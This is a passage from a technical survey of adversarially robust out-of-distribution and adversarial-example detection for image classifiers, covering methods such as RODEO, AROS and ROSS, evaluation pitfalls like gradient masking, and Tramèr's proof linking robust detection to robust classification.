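When images from both known and unknown classes were attacked at 4/255, ALOE's AUROC in this retest was 37.3%, far below the 75.5% that Chen and colleagues had reported at the same attack strength. But the retested version also did worse without any attack, with an AUROC of 84.3% instead of 98%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the earlier defences at 8/255 and list Food-101, a set of food photographs, as their outlier training data. If they also used Food-101 to train ALOE, that alone could explain some of the drop.

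The choice of OOD sets also mattered. At 8/255, with both in-distribution and OOD images attacked, ALOE's AUROC was about 50% on the scene collections LSUN and iSUN and at most 23% on every other set. Three of the six OOD sets in the original tests were versions of LSUN and iSUN. The retest therefore shows that ALOE's robustness doesn't extend to larger budgets and other images, but the original figures could still be correct.

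ATD extracts features with a network that has already been adversarially trained, and trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar features come partly from real outliers and partly from a generator trained to fool the discriminator. Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturb the familiar images and the real outliers during training, but found that perturbing the generated features lowered the AUROC. The robust feature extractor is essential, because with an ordinary one the AUROC was 2.9% when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked.

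### Outliers made from familiar images

Adversarial training can prepare a detector only for the kinds of outliers it includes, so *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) generates outliers that resemble the familiar images. For each class label, it uses a language model of word similarity to find related words, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds phrases like "broken screw". It then partly covers a familiar image with noise and uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to turn it into a new image. At each step, it steers the result towards the chosen word with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. Finally, it discards any picture that still matches the original label too well.

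The remaining pictures form one extra class, and the classifier is trained adversarially on all the classes together. The logit of the extra class is the suspicion score.

Mirzaei and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training outliers should lie close to the familiar data. Suppose a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 in every group, familiar images average 0, and the outliers in the test average 4. If the training outliers also average 4, the best threshold is halfway, at 2, and an attacker who can move the feature by 0.5 gets 6.7% of test outliers past it. If the training outliers average 7, the threshold moves to 3.5, and the same attack gets 50% past. Distant training outliers also hurt detection without an attack, raising the share of missed outliers from 2.3% to 31%.

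They also argue that the outliers should be varied. In the same model with more features, training outliers that all lie in one direction leave the opposite direction unprotected.

In experiments by Mirzaei and colleagues, the benefit depended on what the familiar images were. The detector had to recognize images of a single class, or normal images in the medical sets, and reject the others. The researchers attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images with 1,000 steps of PGD, limiting perturbations to 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. Each table cell gives the clean AUROC and then the attacked AUROC, in percent.

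| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Covid-19 chest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 40.7 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 62.7 / 23.4 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 79.6 / 58.3 |

On CIFAR-10, RODEO's generated pictures were less than a point better than ImageNet photographs, which look much like CIFAR-10 images. The generated pictures made a very large difference on digits and medical images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. A defender who already has outliers similar to the training data may therefore gain little from generating more.

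On clean images from eleven datasets, RODEO's average AUROC was 83.7%, compared with 90.1% for Transformaly, a detector built on a pretrained transformer. Under attack, RODEO averaged 63.5% and Transformaly 3.7%. Some of the gap on clean images may come from Transformaly's pretraining rather than from RODEO's adversarial training.

### Features that return to a stable point

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tried to avoid using any outlier images. Their method, AROS, starts with a classifier adversarially trained on familiar images and removes its last layer to get features. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples points from the regions of very low density to use as artificial OOD features.

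AROS then passes the features z through a neural ordinary differential equation, a network h that describes how they change over time:

dz/dt = h(z)

A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because features there stop changing. The equilibrium is stable if features that start close to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also move back to it. In one dimension, if h(z) = −2(z − z*) and an attack pushes the feature 0.3 away from z*, the distance after one unit of time is 0.3 · exp(−2), or about 0.04. If the −2 were +2, the distance would grow to about 2.2.

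With many features, the −2 becomes the matrix of derivatives of h at the equilibrium, and small displacements die out if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Eigenvalues are hard to control during training, so Mirzaei and Mathis use a simpler condition that guarantees negative real parts. Every diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Their training loss pushes familiar and artificial OOD features toward separate stable points. A final layer with perpendicular weight vectors keeps those points far apart and outputs the suspicion score.

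The theorem behind AROS covers only small displacements near an equilibrium. It doesn't specify how large they can be, and the encoder may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. If that change moves an OOD image into the region around a familiar equilibrium, the same dynamics will pull it towards the wrong answer. How well AROS resists perturbations of a given size therefore has to be measured experimentally.

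Mirzaei and Mathis report that their detector, AROS, reached an AUROC of 80.1% under attack with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, up from a previous best of 37.8%. With the datasets swapped, it reached 67.0%, up from 29.0%. The abstract gives no perturbation budget for these figures, but in their tests with 1,000-step PGD attacks on both familiar and OOD images, no other detector stayed above 50% at 8/255.

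AROS probably loses some performance on clean images because its features come from adversarial training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on familiar images lowered the clean AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to 87.2%, even at a budget of 1/255.

### Smoothing over noisy copies

All these defences require new training. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, instead changed how an existing classifier's scores are computed. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image with random noise and applies an ordinary confidence score, such as MSP, to each. It takes the median m of the 25 scores and their median distance d from m. It then computes:

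ROSS = min(q, m) + max(0, m − q) · (1 + λ / d)

Here a high score means familiar, λ is 0.05, and 95% of held-out familiar images have medians above q. Suppose q is 2 and two images both have a median of 5. If d is 0.05 for one and 0.5 for the other, their ROSS scores are 8 and 5.3. An image with a median of 1.5, which is below q, scores 1.5 however stable it is. Stoica and colleagues expect scores to vary more between noisy copies for OOD images than for familiar ones. They limit the bonus for stability to images with m above q because some very strange images get low scores that hardly vary.

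An image's ROSS score is above q exactly when its median is above q. A defender who sets the threshold at q, to accept 95% of familiar images, would therefore reject the same images using the median alone. The bonus matters only at stricter thresholds. On clean images, its effect on AUROC was mixed. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7% with the GEN score but lowered it from 87.5% to 84.4% with the energy score. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it made almost no difference with GEN.

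Stoica and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD to attack either the familiar images or the OOD images, but not both at once. The table gives the AUROC in percent for these two cases, in that order, on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets. The fDBD score estimates how far an image lies from the class boundaries, and PRO perturbs each image to lower its confidence before scoring it.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
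|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.4 / 57.8 | 48.7 / 25.1 | 27.9 / 3.8 |
| ROSS with MSP | 77.7 / 77.7 | 69.7 / 70.0 | 52.3 / 52.7 |
| fDBD | 76.2 / 69.5 | 58.9 / 43.5 | 35.5 / 17.9 |
| PRO with fDBD | 82.7 / 74.9 | 72.4 / 47.6 | 54.1 / 19.6 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0 / 81.0 | 74.3 / 74.6 | 59.1 / 58.8 |

PRO did much better when the attacker altered familiar images than OOD images, while ROSS did about equally well in both cases. Stoica and colleagues attribute this to ROSS measuring variation in all directions, whereas PRO always pushes the score down. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, ROSS did worse than chance with every base score they tried, though still much better than those base scores alone.

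Adding more noise lowers the AUROC on clean images. With GEN on CIFAR-10, a noise level of 0.025 gave a clean AUROC of 91.2%, which fell to 18.9% when OOD images were attacked at 8/255. At the chosen level of 0.1, the AUROC was 84.7% on clean images and 54.3% under attack. At 0.25, it was 58.8% and 50.5%, so the noise had destroyed most of the useful information. Plain MSP averages about 89.8% on the same clean CIFAR-10 tests in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, while ROSS with MSP averaged 84.2%. Processing all 25 copies together on a graphics card raised the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

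The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the base score on a single image and did not account for the noise, the median or the bonus. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that averaged gradients over random noise. They tested it at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 against a version of ROSS with five copies, and the AUROC was about three points higher than under the simpler attack. They conclude that the simpler attack was the better choice at this noise level. But an attacker who knows the whole detector can always reuse the simpler attack's images, so the result could equally mean that the adaptive search was poor. Tramèr and colleagues had completely defeated another noise-based detector by optimizing over noisy copies.

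### Which results can be compared

The recent figures mostly come from different tests. At 8/255, RODEO's results are averages over many OOD sets with both sides (in-distribution and OOD inputs) attacked, AROS's best-known result is for a single difficult pair of datasets, and ROSS's results are for attacks on one side at a time. For plain MSP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Chen and colleagues got an AUROC of 1.2% with both sides attacked, while Stoica and colleagues got 68.4% and 57.8% with one side attacked. The networks and OOD sets also differed, but a gap that large probably comes mainly from whether one or both sides were attacked.

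RODEO, ATD and ALOE can be compared directly because Mirzaei and colleagues attacked all three with the same 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, perturbing images from both known and unknown classes. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, first on clean images and then under attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 97.8 / 5.0 | 79.3 / 24.9 |
| ATD | 94.3 / 69.1 | 87.7 / 54.8 |
| RODEO | 93.2 / 69.5 | 88.1 / 64.7 |

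RODEO and ATD were nearly tied on CIFAR-10, and RODEO led by ten points on CIFAR-100. ALOE's 5.0% probably comes from a version trained with a small perturbation budget, since its clean score is close to the one Chen and colleagues reported at 1/255.

The table's caption lists only CIFAR-100 as the OOD data for CIFAR-10, and only CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100, but the text describes an average over several OOD sets. The text is probably right, because ATD's scores nearly match its 2022 average over eight OOD sets. This means AROS's 80.1% can't be compared with RODEO's 69.5%. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 alone, the best earlier detector in Mirzaei and Mathis's comparison scored only 37.8%.

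Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ALOE, ATOM and OSAD, which they had no part in developing, and all three defences did badly. The attack results for the newer defences are less independent. ATD's authors tested it themselves, and three of them also worked on RODEO, the source of ATD's later results. Hossein Mirzaei is an author of both RODEO and AROS, and the figures for ROSS come from its own authors.

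## How to tell whether an attack test was strong enough

For many recent detectors, the only attack results come from the people who built them. A low success rate in these tests can mean that few images evade the detector or that the attack was bad at finding them. For example, the dropout detector seemed to resist Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack, and only their second showed that it was weak.

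*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a claim of robustness to a mathematical theorem and the attack test to its proof. A reader who finds a faulty step can reject a proof without proving the theorem false. Likewise, a reader who shows that the attack was too weak has good reason to doubt the claim, even without finding a stronger attack.

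### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradient that attacks follow missing, wrong or useless, but don't remove the adversarial images. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers that reported resistance to white-box attacks, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of the methods relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

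One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value x, from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With l levels, entry k is 1 if x is above k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising x to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, although raising x to 0.71 would flip the seventh entry.

Athalye and colleagues still used the real encoding to compute the classifier's output. Only when computing the gradient did they replace entry k with a ramp:

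ramp_k(x) = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

At x = 0.66, the ramp has a slope of 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the others, so the attack again has a direction in which to change the pixel. The gradient is only approximate, but it works well enough over many steps. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, the classifier kept 50% accuracy under the inventors' own attack and 0% under the new one. A version that added adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

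Randomness can also mask the gradient, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, and the defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. A third cause is repetition. If a defence runs a network 50 times in a row and each pass halves the gradient, less than a trillionth of it remains.

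### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack got stuck:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which should be at least as strong.
- An attack without access to the parameters does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images within the budget where the gradient attack finds none.
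- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The third sign is especially useful for detectors. With no limit on the change, an attacker could turn a photograph of a truck into an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the classifier would label a cat and the detector would normally accept. If an attack with no limit can't find any such image, its search method is poor.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its inventors' white-box attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version only to 80%, while adversarial images made on a different network reduced it to 67%. Lapid and colleagues' attacks on RADAR showed a version of the fifth sign, since they generally succeeded less often at larger budgets.

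The third sign appeared in tests of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues used in 2018 to tell adversarial images from clean ones. It compares the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours among clean images, measured in a layer's activations:

LID(x) = −1 / ( average over i of log(rᵢ / r_k) )

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is estimated from an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4, and distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The detector treats high values as suspicious. Ma and colleagues added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and the modified attack never succeeded.

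Athalye and colleagues found that the gradient points the wrong way because it depends only on the current nearest neighbours, which change as the image moves. They then ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial images with changes of up to about 4/255. The classifier labelled only 2% of them correctly, and the detector accepted 97%, nearly the same share as for unaltered images. Ma and colleagues had presented LID as a way to study adversarial images, not as a defence, but their failed attack had made it look hard to evade.

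In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated this kind of troubleshooting with six indicators that monitor a gradient attack while it runs and suggest fixes. They tried the indicators on more than 15 models. Warning signs can reveal a bad attack, but Athalye and colleagues caution that they may not cover every case of gradient masking. An attack that shows none of them may still be too weak.

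### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct check, which they call an active test. They alter the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the original attack to see whether it finds one. For a clean image x, the test works as follows:

1. Draw many random images inside the perturbation budget around x, usually 999, and usually one image on the budget's boundary.
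2. Compute the features of all these images with the original classifier.
3. Replace the classifier's last layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train it to give x and the inner images label 0 and the boundary image label 1.
4. Run the attack on the new classifier, starting from x.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, the boundary image is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and has a different label from x. If the layer can't separate them, the tester skips x. The score is the share of images x for which the attack finds any image with label 1, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. The earlier layers stay the same, so if one of them hides the gradient, it still hinders the attack, but the tester now knows that an adversarial example exists.

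The test also has to be hard enough. Zimmermann and colleagues measure its difficulty by trying random images within the budget. If random guessing succeeds about as often as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the attack never scores high on a version where random guessing scores much lower, the results don't establish that the attack is strong enough.

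### The regular and inverted tests for detectors

In the regular test for a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues redraw the boundary image until the detector accepts it. The attack must then find an image that has the new label and that the detector accepts. If the attack works by copying the features of a clean image from another class, the tester can also train the new layer on accepted images from outside the perturbation budget.

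Used alone, this test can be too easy, because the detector was built for a different task and may rarely flag the images near x. An attack could then pass while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the planted image is one that the detector flags and the attacker tries to find a flagged image.

Suppose an attack ignores the detector, and the detector flags 4% of the images the attack finds. The attack can score as much as 0.96 on the regular test, which is a pass, but it scores only about 0.04 on the inverted test. If the detector flags half of the images, the attack scores about 0.5 on both. To do well on both tests, an attack normally has to control the detector's output as well as the classifier's.

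### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the active test to the original attacks from thirteen published defences, ten without a detector and three with one. Eleven of the thirteen attacks failed the test, including all three on detectors. These detectors included Honeypot and the noise-based one by Roth and colleagues, both of which other researchers had already defeated.

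The third, ML-LOO, had not been independently retested. The original attack on it targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that fooled the classifier while matching the features of a clean image. The new attack scored 0.99, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

The original attack on another defence, which had no detector, scored only 0.04. This low score led to the discovery of a bug that let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the attack's score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from about 60% to at most 1%.

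The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because its two-class classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to pass.

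A low score doesn't prove that a defence is weak, either. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken their defences. Their failure means only that still stronger attacks may exist. All thirteen defences in the study were much weaker than claimed, so the study can't show how often a sound test of a robust defence would fail.

### Scoring the worst case over several attacks

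An evaluator who runs several attacks has to combine the results. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) runs a group of attacks with the same norm and budget on each clean image and discards the altered images that don't fool the classifier. It counts the clean image as detected only if the detector catches all the remaining altered images.

Suppose three attacks each fool the classifier on the same 100 images, and the detector catches each attack on 90 of them. If it misses the same ten images every time, it catches all three attacks on 90 images. If it misses a different ten each time, 30 images have a miss, and it catches all three attacks on only 70. If the misses are independent, the expected number is about 73. A table that gives one detection rate per attack would show 90% for every attack in all three cases.

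Athalye and colleagues had already advised evaluators in 2018 to use the best attack for each image instead of the best attack on average. This approach simulates an attacker who can try images on a copy of the detector and keep one that passes. An attacker without a copy might set off alarms before finding an image that works.

Granese and colleagues combined well-known attack methods with four different losses. One of the losses they added to the usual cross-entropy was based on Gini impurity:

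1 − √(p₁² + … + p_K²)

For two classes, one minus the L2 norm of the predicted probabilities is 0.29 when the probabilities are equal and 0.01 when they are 99% and 1%. Maximizing this quantity moves an image towards the class boundary, whereas maximizing cross-entropy moves it deep into a wrong class. A detector that has learned to recognize one of these kinds of image may easily miss the other.

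The evaluation covered five detectors. NSS uses statistics of natural images, and MagNet checks how well a network trained on clean images can reconstruct the input. Each table cell gives the AUROC and then the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, in percent, averaged over groups of attacks.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 90.7 / 29.3 | 71.8 / 66.1 |
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | 51.5 / 93.9 | 53.0 / 95.2 |
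| LID | 85.4 / 41.1 | 64.0 / 81.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 72.8 / 71.3 | 66.4 / 73.6 |
| MagNet | 93.4 / 29.8 | 64.6 / 69.7 |

On CIFAR-10, even the best detector would have to flag about two thirds of clean images to catch 95% of the attacked ones. This was partly because the tests included attacks that weren't in the training data for NSS, LID and the kernel density detector, which were trained only on PGD images at a budget of about 8/255. The worst-case rule itself affected some detectors less than others. It lowered NSS's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by at most about five points compared with any single loss.

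Feature squeezing's score changed much more. Against L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 92.8% with cross-entropy, 73.5% with Gini impurity and 75.4% under the worst-case rule. Granese and colleagues explain that the worst-case score can be higher than the Gini score because the two cover different images. If the Gini attack fails to fool the classifier on an image, that image is left out of the Gini score. It still counts in the worst-case score if another attack succeeds, and that score can rise if the detector catches the other attack.

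MEAD's scores depend on which attacks the evaluator includes, so results from different collections of attacks aren't comparable. The averages in the table also include budgets as large as half the brightness range, and Granese and colleagues found that larger changes were easier to detect. None of the attackers knew about the detector, so a white-box attack could do considerably more damage than these results suggest.

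### Advice for evaluators

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study with advice for researchers who propose a defence, and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it. They recommended testing with strong iterative attacks, since many detectors that catch the gradient sign method fail against stronger attacks. They also recommended attacking the detector with full knowledge of its parameters, using a loss that is small only when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

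They also recommend reporting true and false positive rates, or at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives. Accuracy alone can hide the difference between a useful detector and a useless one. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has the same 60% accuracy as one that catches every attack but flags 80% of clean images.

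Testing on MNIST alone isn't enough, because several defences that worked there failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to release their code, so that others don't have to rebuild the defence before attacking it.

Athalye and colleagues add that a paper should state exactly what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change the input. They see little point in limiting the attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, because an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds. Researchers should run the final adaptive attack after the design is finished, and run a new one if they later change the defence.

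Evaluators should calculate the detection rate using only the altered images that fool the classifier. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images and 60 of them fool the classifier. The detector flags 45 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40. It has caught 75% of the successful attacks, but counting all 100 images would put its detection rate at 50%. If it had flagged all of the other 40, counting all 100 would have put the rate at 85%. In both cases, 15% of the altered images fooled the classifier and went unflagged, and a paper should report this figure alongside the detection rate.

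Readers can also compare a detector's claimed robustness with the best results for robust classifiers, since Florian Tramèr proved that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

### What recent papers do

*Learning to Verify* follows most of this advice. Its detector is a second network that flags an image if it gives the classifier's answer a low probability. The paper reports white-box attacks with 80 or more steps on three datasets, counts only successful attacks, checks that the changes stay within the budget, and comes with code. It doesn't report an active test or a worst-case score over its attacks.

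The detection rate at 1% false positives matters because a detector can miss most attacks at that rate despite a much higher AUROC. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 79.1% but caught only 21.5% of successful attacks at 1% false positives. Under an L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, its AUROC was 64.5% and it caught 1.4%. These results are modest, but MSP, energy and a simplified Mahalanobis score did far worse when attacked directly with PGD, missing about 97% to 100% of successful attacks.

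*GraphRectify*, by the same two researchers, also uses three datasets and attacks that target the detector. It reports AUROC and accuracy at a fixed threshold, which don't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a 1% false positive rate. Its attacks always weight the classifier and detector losses equally, although Bryniarski and colleagues had shown that a fixed weight can make an attack fail. *USAD* (2026) describes a white-box PGD attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that also uses fixed weights to combine the two objectives. *GeoDetect* (2026), which covers models that combine images and text, includes an attack based on selective gradient descent, a method designed to avoid the problem with fixed weights.

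In its standard test, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* uses a separate detector for each of five attack families, trained on that attack. A real defender wouldn't know which of the five detectors to use. The paper's other tests, with a detector trained only on PGD and with attacks aimed at the detector, are closer to what a defender would face.

These five papers all consider an attacker who knows the detector, but they aren't a representative sample. The MACS paper, for example, doesn't consider such an attacker. No survey seems to count how many recent detector papers include a white-box test or report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

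The closest available count is about whether papers link to code, and it covers defences of all kinds. To build a benchmark for AI systems that try to break defences, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) used a language model to find 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, removed those that didn't link to code, and then selected 211 by hand. That is 13% of the original list, but the share of papers with code could be much higher, because the selection also removed papers that weren't clearly about defences or were too similar to others.

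## What has been proved about detection

Unlike an attack test, a mathematical proof can rule out a better attack, but only under the conditions it assumes. In this field, those conditions are often narrower than a defender would like.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting an altered image isn't much easier than classifying it, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Anyone with a detector that resists all attacks of size 8/255 can use it to build a classifier that resists all attacks of size 4/255.

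Tramèr counts a classifier with a detector as robust on a clean image x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within the budget ε. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. The new classifier then handles a possibly altered input x′ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts x′, output the class.
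2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and output the class of that image.
3. If no such image exists, output a random class.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at 8/255, and an attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to get x′. If the detector accepts x′, the label is correct, because x′ is well within 8/255 of x. If it rejects x′, the search must succeed, because x itself lies within 4/255 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image u first, but the triangle inequality limits how far u can be from x:

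‖u − x‖ ≤ ‖u − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255

The detector accepts u, and u is within 8/255 of x, so its label is correct too.

The classifier can therefore fail at 4/255 only on images where the detector fails at 8/255. If the detector fails on a share β of images, the classifier fails on at most the same share. The classifier's error on clean images is also no higher than the detector's, counting rejected clean images as errors.

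Coding theory uses the same argument. If a sender repeats every bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three, because two flips can't turn 000 into 111. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is nearer.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at 4/255, Tramèr builds a detector that rejects an input if any image within 4/255 of it gets a different label. Suppose the detector accepts x′, which is 8/255 away from x. The image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both. It has the same label as x′ because the detector accepted x′, and it has the correct label because the classifier is robust around x, so the label of x′ is correct. But this detector also rejects clean images near a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

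Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, which is slightly too general, because the proof requires an image halfway between two others. Such an image always exists for the L∞ and L2 norms. But if distance is the number of changed pixels, no image is halfway between two that differ in one pixel.

### The cost of the search

The search in step 2 is too large to run in practice. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, so there are as many as 9³⁰⁷² images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search is much faster but might miss every accepted image, and the classifier would then have to guess.

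The proof therefore doesn't settle whether robust detection is easier than robust classification when computing time is limited. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier takes too much computation, but Tramèr notes that his reduction can't extend those results to detectors.

Tramèr still thinks a very robust slow classifier of this kind would be a surprise. It needs no more training data than the detector did, and growing evidence suggests that a lack of data, not of computing power, limits robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending that to new images. The slow classifier also does its extra computing only after training, when it can no longer learn. He says he doesn't know whether unlimited computing would help.

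Limits that hold for every classifier, however slow, do extend to detectors. If no classifier can be robust on some task at a budget of ε, no detector can be robust on it at 2ε. (The paper gives ε/2 at this point, but its theorem supports only 2ε.)

### Fourteen detectors compared with classifiers

The reduction gives readers a way to check a detector's claims. Tramèr converts published error rates into a minimum for the robust accuracy that a paper implicitly claims:

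robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images)

One CIFAR-10 detector flagged up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks within an L2 budget of 4, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10%. The implied accuracy may be higher than 56%, because adding the three rates can count the same image twice.

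He did this for 14 detectors. The table shows seven of them, most of which appeared in earlier sections.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| One detector per class (Yin, Kolouri and Rohde) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
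| Noise test (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis score | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Three networks (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than any known at the time. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of them, but not the extra-class detector, whose implied classifier scored 98% against the best known 94%, or an ImageNet detector, with 7% against 5%. The most extreme case was an MNIST detector tested at an L2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

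Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. Some did not claim this much, and for those the comparison shows only that their fixed attacks must have been far weaker than the best possible attack.

A detector can also pass this check and still be useless. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed because its reported results implied nothing remarkable, but Tramèr and his co-authors had already got every altered image past it in 2020.

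Certified defences, whose robustness has a mathematical proof, make a better comparison because no stronger attack can push their accuracy below the proven level. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector Tramèr lists had 37% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. With the budgets doubled to 16/255 and 8/255, the figures were 32% and 33%. The option to reject images thus seems to let a defence withstand perturbations about twice as large with similar robust accuracy, as the theorem suggests.

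The same calculation applies to newer detectors. Lapid and colleagues reported in 2024 that 99.8% of attacks on RADAR failed at 8/255. If the detector flagged 5% of clean images and the classifier was the most accurate in their paper, the implied robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 89%. That would imply a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 4/255, ten percentage points above the best result Tramèr gives for training without extra data. His figure dates from 2021, so a comparison made today needs the current record.

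### Why confidence rises far from the training data

Most of the classifiers discussed so far use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become almost certain of their answers if an input moves far enough in almost any direction, even though it then looks nothing like the training data.

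A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If we multiply an input x by a growing number a, the point moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the point can't return to one it has left, and it must eventually stay in the same region for good. From then on:

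zₖ(a·x) = a · (vₖ · x) + bₖ

Here vₖ and bₖ are the weights and constant for class k in that region. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest vₖ · x and the other logits grows linearly with a. With two classes and logits of 2a and a, the top probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), which is 0.73 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 5 and 0.99995 at a = 10. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

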